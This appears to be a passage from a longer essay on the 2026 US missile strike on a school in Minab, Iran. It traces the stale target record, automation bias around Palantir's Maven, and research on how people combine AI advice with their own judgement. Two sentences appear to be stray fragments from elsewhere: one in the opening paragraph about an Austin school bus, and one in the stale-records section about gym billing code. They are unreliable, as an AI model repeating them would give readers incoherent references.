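On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the US military fired missiles at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The helper who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus could look at live video of it, but the military's staff reportedly relied on a record that had been wrong for about ten years. The targeting database still listed the building as part of a naval base. Anyone could have found out online that it was a school, and at least one American analyst had reportedly noticed changes there.

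### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...".

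Other counts differ. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, gives at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. In March The Washington Post (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. According to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. The most recent counts agree closely, so 156 or 157 is probably near the truth.

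The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, has said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base. President Trump suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. But Cohen's sources say that within a week the military's own damage assessment pointed to a US strike, and an unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit.

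The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 26 November, when O'Connor wrote about it. Lawmakers say that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections. Satellite images and the UN mission's findings establish what happened to the building, but without the inquiry, nearly everything known about decisions inside the military comes from unnamed officials. Some of them may want to blame another agency or the software.

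### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the naval force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and pink and blue walls appeared. The school also had an online presence for years.

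The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central Command, still labelled the building as part of the base in its records. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to set the strike's coordinates without checking it against current images.

An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst's digital tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the site several times after 2019 without correcting the entry, and Senator Kaine (2026) has asked the Pentagon why they kept approving the building as a military target.

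The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had already been there for roughly three years, so the age of the imagery can't fully explain the mistake. An analyst who saw only the 2019 image might have taken the fence for an ordinary wall inside a base, because the separation is obvious only when the image is compared with an earlier one. In Endsley's terms, this would be a failure of comprehension rather than perception.

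*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), an essay by a former intelligence officer, speculates that reviewers could approve the site repeatedly because someone working through hundreds of targets finds it easier to leave an existing assessment alone than to argue for a change. The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a precedent. The US believed the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Chinese diplomats had told the State Department about their move there, but nobody had recorded the move in the military database. Several agencies validated the target, in effect repeating one mistake by the CIA.

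Analysts may also have given the Minab base little attention. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had traditionally treated Iran's navy as a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

### What Maven and Claude did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan strikes in one program. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. With its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

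Whether Maven contributed to the strike on the school is disputed. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and that the military's records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which would be automation bias. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

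In March, Albergotti (2026) sided with Palantir in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. By this account, the base was a fixed target on a list that people had compiled over decades, while AI at that time mostly helped the military find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

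The two accounts could both be true. People could have mistakenly put the building on the list years ago, and Maven could then have repeated their mistake by recommending it from that list. Albergotti's confident conclusion that AI was not to blame now seems premature, since it came six months before Bloomberg's investigation.

The role of Anthropic's language model Claude is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. None of these accounts connects Claude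 to the choice of the school.

*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Cooper has also said a human always decides what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes this was true at Minab, and Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human decision. The main uncertainty is what information that human had.

### The checks before the strike

The military had several chances to catch the error. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare new and old satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

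US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but nobody has established whether it ordered vetting.

In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had received messages saying that the intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The commanders went ahead anyway, and two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", because checking would have delayed the target lists.

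These warnings reached the commanders, but apparently said only that many records were old. The analyst's 2019 note, which concerned this particular building, never reached them. The commanders could therefore have known that their list probably contained mistakes without knowing that it included a school.

Staffing had also shrunk. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site, and linked this to staff cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first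 led Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that it was already hard to find people for it in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The US made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and according to O'Connor, it had hit 13,000 targets after a month.

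### Why another approval adds little

A stale record is a form of missing context in which the missing fact is whatever has changed since someone last checked. The older the record, the more likely such a change becomes. In an invented example, a military has 1,000 sites on its list and recorded all of them correctly seven years ago. Each year, 1% of the sites that were still military stop being military. The share of records that are now wrong is

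$$1-(1-0.01)^7\approx 0.068$$

or about 68 sites.

Three officers now approve each target in turn, but all three see only the record. All 68 wrong targets pass all three reviews because the records look the same whether a building has become a school or is still a barracks. Rerunning the supplied example on the gym billing code was similarly uninformative because both correct and defective code passed.

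If one of the officers compares a current image with an old one and notices four out of five changes, about 14 wrong targets remain. If all three do this and their oversights are independent, fewer than one remains on average. Several approvals add little unless the approvers have different information or look at it afresh, and the agencies that approved the embassy in Belgrade as a target did neither.

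Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem. A Central Command officer who distrusted Maven's recommendation might sensibly have looked up the site in the official database. The entry would have matched the recommendation and reassured the officer, even though the recommendation may have been based on that same entry. Some radiologists made a similar mistake when they counted one shadow on an X-ray twice. The officer's scepticism would have helped only if he or she had checked another source, such as a recent photograph, a map or a colleague who knew the area.

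The warnings about old data gave the commanders a reason to look for errors. In the invented example, knowing that the records are seven years old makes it worthwhile to check them all, even though their age doesn't show which 68 are wrong. At 15 minutes per site, checking all 1,000 would take 250 hours, or 25 hours each for ten analysts. That delay matters just before a war, but it is short compared with the years reportedly spent preparing the real target list.

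### Three explanations

One possible explanation for the strike is that the bad data would have misled people with or without AI. Another is that the software did not show its users how old the data was. A third is that the pace of work eliminated the step where someone would have checked the data. More than one may be true, but they call for different remedies, and the inquiry's records could help determine which ones apply.

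| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Bad data would have misled any process | Unhurried reviewers who worked without Maven also approved the site |
| The software hid the data's age | Maven displayed the site without the date or the warning held in the database behind it |
| The pace of work removed the check | Staff normally re-vetted records this old, but commanders skipped the step for this list |

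The repeated approvals support the first explanation. For years before the war, reviewers had no need to prepare 1,000 targets for a single day, and they still left the entry unchanged. The embassy bombing also shows that a slower process can fail in the same way without any AI. The data would have misled any process that relied on that one database, but not every process, because the analyst in 2019 noticed the changes.

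CNN's reporting counts against the second explanation, at least for senior commanders, who reportedly knew the data was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were in the platform used to develop targets, which would make it even harder to argue that software concealed them. Officers who reviewed individual sites in Maven may still have seen no date or warning. Saved copies of their screens, or logs of what each person opened, would settle this.

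The sources' talk of "expediency" supports the third explanation. But another review would not necessarily have caught the mistake, since earlier reviews had missed it. It would have needed current images and someone willing to question the label. The military could test this by giving the old file, mixed in with files on real bases, to analysts who don't know about the case. Some would have plenty of time and others very little, and only some would have current images. If the analysts with plenty of time but no current images still approved the school as a target, haste alone would not explain the strike.

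The present evidence best supports a combination of the first and third explanations, that the record was wrong long before the war and that commanders passed up a chance to correct it. This fits what an official defending the inquiry's delay told CNN, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

It remains unclear how much Maven's speed mattered. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but turned it into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Speed need not reduce verification, because staff who save several hours on a target list can spend them checking it. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate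 as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. On that view, the harm came from the decision to use the saved time for more strikes, which the software made possible.

The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the US failed to take them. The argument is strong in this case because verification required only a recent image or an internet search.

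### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more publicly available information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

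Adding open-source material is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it gives reviewers information that does not come from the military's own database. It might well have alerted them to the school in Minab, which was easy to find online. It would help less with a clinic that has no website. An officer who gets used to these searches might even take a lack of results as a sign that a building is military.

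Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a converted building, a person has to enter the correction, and until then anyone who uses the database without Maven sees the old label. Some defence officials and outside experts doubt that the changes will prevent another strike based on wrong intelligence.

More flags won't help if commanders can ignore them. In February they reportedly went ahead despite warnings. Suppose Maven flags 200 proposed targets as possibly civilian, and 20 of them are. A hurried commander who sees that nine in ten flags are false alarms may dismiss them all. The tighter procedures would guard against this only if a flagged target stayed off the strike list until someone had checked recent evidence and recorded what it showed. The published accounts don't establish whether Central Command now requires that.

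There is also little evidence that AI protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. That system was much less capable than the current one, and many things besides software affect how many civilians die in a campaign, so the finding is weak evidence of how the new checks will perform. But it does mean that Central Command is relying on an untested benefit. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has meanwhile cut civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant can help the remaining staff handle more cases, but fewer people are left to notice its mistakes.

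Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks the most important safeguard is to check the results of strikes, because without these checks a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

After Minab, that check was incomplete. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally fully reviews the intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered such a review by early July. They also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, which could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review and the two could not run at once. One of Cohen's sources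 disputed this.

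## Displays, timing of advice and division of cases: methods tested

Central Command's changes to Maven give analysts more information before a strike. It helps only if it is relevant to the decision, arrives in time and stands out from everything else on the screen. Researchers have tried to meet those conditions by redesigning displays and changing when advice appears. They have also worked on rules for choosing which cases a person should decide.

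### From the operator's goals to the screen

In Endsley's design method, the designer does a goal-directed task analysis before designing the screen. The designer lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires at the three levels of awareness. SA Technologies' *Design*, a description by Endsley's own company, says its designers then build on this analysis using more than 50 principles.

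An air traffic controller's goals include keeping aircraft apart, and one of the decisions is whether to turn one of a pair. Part of an invented analysis might look like this:

| Level | What the controller needs to know | Does the conflict-warning program have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Position, height and speed of both aircraft | Yes, from radar |
| Perception | The descent that one pilot has just acknowledged | No |
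| Comprehension | Whether the warning allows for that descent | No |
| Projection | How close the aircraft will pass | Only if neither changes height |

The right-hand column, an addition to the method, shows the designer where the controller has information that the program lacks. A simple remedy is to print the assumption on the warning, such as "if both aircraft hold their present height". A controller who has just heard the pilot acknowledge a descent can then see that the warning doesn't account for the descent.

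Like SAGAT's questions, the list can cover only facts that someone can name in advance. It also needs updating, because if engineers connect the program to the radio, the printed assumption becomes false and will mislead the controller until someone removes it.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, writes that operators need to understand what information an automated system has and lacks about the current situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle upcoming situations. A transparency display shows such things during the task.

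Jessie Chen and colleagues divided this information into three levels in 2014, parallel to the levels of situation awareness. For the conflict-warning program, they might look like this:

1. **What the system is doing.** The program recommends turning one aircraft left.
2. **Why.** Radar shows two aircraft at the same height on crossing tracks.
3. **What it expects.** Without a turn they will pass about 3 miles apart in two minutes, give or take a mile.

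None of the three levels automatically reveals missing context. The second comes closest because it can show which data the program used, but the controller still has to notice that those data don't include the radio.

The National Academies committee uses "explanation" to mean a backward-looking account of the reasons for an output. The early medical program MYCIN, for example, could print the chain of rules behind its advice. The committee expects that when time is short, explanations will help mainly with the next decision, because a busy operator can't absorb them during the current one. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance even when they contain no new information.

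The experiments on transparency displays are fairly encouraging. The committee describes a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, which added the levels one at a time. Adding the reasoning to the basic display increased correct use of the system's advice by 11% and correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding uncertainty information increased correct use by only 2%, but correct rejection by a further 14%. People who have context the model lacks need to reject its bad advice, so uncertainty information, the third level, may be the most valuable for this purpose.

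The result for reasoning seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, in which people who read an AI's reasoning deferred to it more. One difference is that the reasoning in the hiring experiment left out the AI's doubts. Showing reasons without uncertainty may therefore be worse than showing only a recommendation or showing both reasons and uncertainty, though neither study tested this directly.

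Christopher Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 transparency studies in 2022 and found significant support for the idea that transparency reduces the harm of being out of the loop. The National Academies committee agrees that the benefit is real but notes that the studies displayed very different kinds of information, so they don't establish which kinds are worth displaying. Most studies found no increase in workload, but at least one found that information about uncertainty increased it, and too much information sometimes made things worse. Some researchers doubt that people in demanding military work have any attention to spare for a transparency display, and would put the information into training, planning and debriefing instead.

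### Labels for old data

The committee lists missing data, unreliable sources, conflicting sources and outdated data among the reasons to doubt a system's data. A display can mark all of these. On a target record, a label might read "building type: entered 2013, last compared with imagery 2019". A label on a child-welfare score could give the date of the newest record it includes, so that a screener knows the score doesn't include last week's report.

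The flight-planning experiments described below show how such a label can fail. Pilots could switch a weather map between current conditions and a forecast for an hour ahead. Some looked at the forecast while planning the first part of a flight, which was only minutes away, and seemed unaware of which map was on the screen. Layton, Smith and McCoy, who ran the experiment, concluded that a display must make its own state very obvious, because just showing the information is not enough.

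A date also can't show whether anything has changed. If nearly every record in a database is old, nearly every record will carry an age warning, and people will learn to ignore it. Like the flags in Maven, a label would be more effective if it delayed the decision until someone had checked.

### Showing the situation first

A designer can show people the situation that a recommendation is about instead of explaining the recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this on online volunteers. Each volunteer played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt a landing. A simulated AI proposed a path to the surface, and six charts showed how the path rated on measures such as speed and heating. Volunteers chose to land or abort, saw the AI's recommendation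 and then made a final choice.

The experiment varied two things. Before they saw the path, some participants saw the satellite positions, the dust storms and the angle of entry, some saw these and answered questions about them, and some saw none of this information. Separately, half the participants only looked at the six charts, while the other half had to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe.

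Each of the two rounds had 90 participants. In the first round, the AI's verdict on the path was always right. Before they knew that verdict, participants who had seen the conditions agreed with the AI 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Marking the charts had no significant effect.

In the second round, the AI was right in 60% of cases and failed under certain weather conditions. When it was wrong, participants who knew the conditions were significantly less likely to agree with it, but those with the most information about conditions still agreed in roughly 40% of these cases. Marking the charts again had no significant effect, although it made the task more demanding.

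For the first result, Srivastava and colleagues measured agreement with the AI, and they interpret the result as an increase in shared situation awareness. But in the first round, agreeing with the AI was the same as being right, so the result shows that people judge a landing better when they know about the dust storms. The second round is more informative because it shows people using the conditions to reject bad advice. However, the AI's mistakes depended on the weather, which only some groups could see, so the others had little chance of spotting the pattern.

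The conditions were also the facts the AI used, so the experiment supports showing people a model's inputs but doesn't test whether people can contribute a fact the model lacks.

### A tool that trusted the forecast

Airline pilots did have something to contribute in an experiment from the early 1990s. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 of them a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Chance determined which of three versions each pilot used, with ten pilots per version:

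- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route, and the tool calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The tool had both of these functions, and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

All three versions gave access to the same weather data. When the tool searched for a route, it treated the forecast as certain. Pilots know that storms don't always go where forecasters expect, so they could allow for the uncertainty that the search left out.

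The third of the four test cases exposed this weakness. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms. When set to allow no turbulence or rain, the tool recommended an eastern route between two severe storms. That route was safe only if the forecast was exactly right, and summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile. A western route was clearly better. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the pilots who could request a suggestion and four of those who received one automatically.

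In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, four pilots accepted a poor plan with one design, compared with one pilot with another. The paper puts this result strongly, saying the first design led four times as many pilots to accept the plan. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

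The first test case is stronger evidence of a real effect, because the difference was large and significant. All 30 pilots flew north of a storm. The tool's route turned south again close behind the storm, and nine of ten pilots in each of the two groups that could get a suggestion took it. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, while six stayed further from the storm. Both choices were reasonable, but the tool had clearly changed how pilots dealt with the forecast.

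The pilots' comments as they worked suggest why. Pilots who sketched a route past the storm had to choose the next navigation point, so they zoomed in on where the two routes split. They could then see how close one route came to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who had a complete route usually checked it on the national map, where it looked fine.

Blind trust doesn't explain the third case either, because nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out at least one quite different route in detail, more than in the other groups. Several of them drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the tool's route without examining it as strictly. In the debriefing, one of these pilots said he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

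Working alone also led some pilots to choose inefficient routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

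### Whether the advice has to come second

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports on 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. Smith et al. conclude that getting a suggestion early in their own evaluation can change how people assess the situation and, if the suggestion is poor, lead them to a poor decision.

The pilot data only weakly support the remedy of having people judge first and showing them the advice afterwards. Comparing pilots who asked for a suggestion with pilots who received one automatically isolates the effect of timing, and these groups hardly differed (nine against nine in the first case and three against four in the third). The large difference was between pilots who had a suggested route and those who had to construct one.

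The later hiring and Mars experiments can't show what effect deciding first had, because every participant made a decision before learning the AI's verdict. They do show that deciding first is not enough to prevent over-reliance, because participants in both still deferred to the AI when they should have relied on their own information. A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that "cognitive forcing", designs that push people to think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance.

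What people do before they see the advice probably matters more than the order itself. A hiring manager who clicks "hire" has committed to an answer but may not have considered what could make it wrong, whereas a pilot who draws a route leg by leg has to look at the dangerous part of the map. Layton and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the computer finds the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot chooses between them. Choosing would require a close look at the weather, and the computer's routes would still save fuel. They also warned that pilots might fix on the computer's options and miss a better one.

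### Advice that stops people looking

People often find missing context by checking records, making a phone call or ordering a test, all of which take effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) presents a mathematical model of how advice affects that effort. In the model, a person receives advice without effort, updates their beliefs correctly, decides how much further checking is worth the effort, and then acts.

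In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient is severely ill and would gain 3 units from treatment, a 30% chance that the patient is at low risk and would gain 1 unit, and a 60% chance that treatment would do 3 units of harm. Leaving the patient untreated is worth zero. An AI system flags every severe case and no others.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
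|---|---|---|
| Value of the doctor's decisions to patients | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of the doctor's checking | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the doctor orders some tests because they may reveal someone who needs treatment. With the AI, the doctor treats every flagged patient. Unflagged patients are now twice as likely to be harmed by treatment as to gain from it, and the possible gain is only 1 unit, so the doctor sends them all home untested. Some of these low-risk patients would have benefited from treatment. The value of the doctor's decisions falls by 17.6%, although the AI was always right and the doctor reasoned perfectly.

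The doctor is better off overall because the effort saved exceeds the loss, but the patients are not better off. A hospital that recorded only the doctor's workload would therefore count the system as a success.

Advice can also lead a worker to check the wrong thing. In a second example, a worker sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. When advised that a case is probably routine, the worker pays more attention to confirming that and less to telling the important categories apart. The loss in this example is under 1%.

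The paper also proves that this kind of harm can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as clot or no clot, and the person reasons correctly. With three or more states the harm can happen, and somewhat better advice may make things worse before very good advice makes them better. These results assume ideal reasoners with a particular kind of checking cost, so they don't show how often the harm occurs in practice. They do suggest that an organisation should count follow-up tests, calls and record searches, as well as final decisions, before and after it introduces an AI system.

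### When overlapping information does harm

Radiologists who counted the same shadow twice did worse because the model's prediction overlapped with what they already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, shows exactly how much overlap is too much in a simple case.

A person and an AI system both estimate an unknown quantity by averaging cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses five cues and the person knows three of them, λ is 0.6. The person knows how reliable the AI is, but treats its estimate as entirely independent. Let τ stand for precision, which is high when an estimate varies little around the truth: $\tau_0$ for what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ for the person's cues and $\tau_A$ for the AI's. Showing the person the AI's estimate improves their own only if

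$$\tau_A > (\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

If λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, because it adds little and the person counts the rest twice. The formulas in the paper give these average squared errors when λ is 0.6 and both $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are 1:

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
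|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.556 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

The weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse. The person and the middle AI do better together than either does alone, which is called complementarity. The strong AI does best without the person, although the person still has cues that it lacks. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between their cues and the AI's would always add something, so the strong AI does better alone because the person double-counts the shared cues.

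Low overlap can be very valuable. In another of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy people, using unrelated evidence. If only one of them is available and suspects the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both suspect it, the chance rises to 83%, which could justify a risky treatment that one positive result could not.

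Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. This complicates the usual advice to give a model as much data as possible, because adding the doctor's notes to an image model may make it more accurate but also make its judgments more like the doctor's.

The overlap is hard to measure in a real job because doing so requires knowing what the person would have concluded without the AI. Amin and colleagues leave this measurement to future work. Their hypothetical person also makes only one kind of mistake, whereas the radiologists both double-counted the prediction and gave it too little weight.

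### Sending a case to a person

If people are bad at combining a model's advice with their own judgment, an organisation can have either the person or the model decide each case alone, using a deferral rule to assign the cases. The results of the radiology experiment supported this division, but its rule used only the model's prediction and so did not account for context missing from the model's data.

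In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin offer a rule that accounts for unrecorded facts. It learns from records of past decisions and their results. These records are misleading because the people who made the decisions saw things that nobody wrote down.

Gao and Yin illustrate this with a numerical example, retold here with patients. The records of 100 patients look identical, but half the patients have a trait that doctors can see at the bedside and don't record. Patients with the trait gain 2 units from a drug and nothing from rest, while those without it gain 1 unit from rest and nothing from the drug. Doctors choose correctly 80% of the time, so they give the drug to 40 patients with the trait and 10 without it.

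| Policy | Average benefit per patient |
|---|---|
| The doctors' actual decisions | 1.2 |
| The drug for everyone, as estimated from the records | 1.6 |
| The drug for everyone, in reality | 1.0 |

The 50 patients who received the drug gained 1.6 units on average, because the doctors had picked out most of the patients it would help. A program built on the assumption that the records are complete would recommend the drug for everybody. It would decide these patients' treatment instead of leaving it to the doctors, and the patients would be worse off.

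Gao and Yin's method proceeds in four steps:

1. Estimate from the records how likely each kind of patient was to receive each treatment. Here the chance of getting the drug is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.
2. Choose a number Γ (gamma) that limits how far unrecorded facts could have shifted those odds for an individual patient. If Γ is 4, the true odds could be anywhere from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1.
3. Within that limit, find the possibility that is least favourable to the program. Here it is an average benefit of 1.0.
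4. Choose the program's treatments and the division of cases together, so that the result is as good as possible in that worst case. People's decisions have a known record, minus the cost of their time.

In this example, the doctors' 1.2 is higher than the program's guaranteed 1.0, so the patients go to the doctors. If a doctor's time were valued at more than 0.2 units per patient, they would go to the program instead.

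The answer depends on Γ, and the right value can't be determined from the records alone. Someone has to judge how much the doctors' unrecorded knowledge influenced their choices. In the example, the rule sends patients to the doctors only if Γ is above about 2.7. At lower values, it makes the same mistake as the program that assumes complete records, and at very high values it sends people cases that the program could handle.

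Gao and Yin tested the method mostly on simulated decision-makers, using synthetic data, real home-loan records with simulated loan officers, and data from a large stroke trial with simulated doctors and partly simulated outcomes. They also used five real people's labels of sentences as scientific or not, and removed some of the data to imitate missing facts. The method generally did better than people alone, a program alone or a deferral rule that ignored unrecorded facts, provided that Γ was roughly right. When Γ was too high, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. A version that also chose which person should get the case did even better when some people had more unrecorded information than others.

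The rule gives people discretion only where their past results justify it. If bail judges had misused the facts in their reports for some type of defendant, their poor record would make the program more likely to keep those cases.

But Gao and Yin's rule, like the one for X-rays, can't detect when a fact about a particular case is missing from the model's data, so a nurse or relative who knows something unusual about a case needs a separate way to send it to a person.

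A deferral rule may also erode the skills it relies on, because doctors get less practice once the program handles the easy cases. Bainbridge warned of this effect in automation generally. Gao and Yin's simulated doctors don't change, so their tests could not detect this loss of skill.

### Testing people with wrong answers

All these methods can look good in a test where the model is usually right. In the first round of the Mars experiment, participants' final decisions were correct about 90% of the time whether or not they had seen the conditions. A company that ran only this round might have removed the extra screens to save effort. The benefit of the screens became clear in the second round, when the AI was fallible.

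In three of the flight-planning tool's four tests, every route that pilots chose was acceptable, and many pilots were enthusiastic about the tool. Only the fourth test, which involved storms in Texas, showed that a suggestion from the tool could lead experienced pilots towards a dangerous route.

A useful test of a human-AI team therefore measures the same people, or similar ones, under at least three conditions: without the model, with the model when it is right, and with the model when it is wrong. To test the effect of missing context, some of the wrong answers should look reasonable given the model's data, and the person should have access to information that shows they are wrong. Each condition needs its own score, because a good average can hide harm in the cases where people most needed to overrule the model.

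Designers' predictions can't reliably replace such tests. Layton and colleagues expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, and designed the Texas case to show this. They did not foresee the same effect with the first storm, and admitted that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as their pilots did.

The tests also need enough participants. If 10% of pilots would choose a bad route with one version of the tool and 40% with another, an experiment needs a little over 30 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Layton and colleagues had ten per version.
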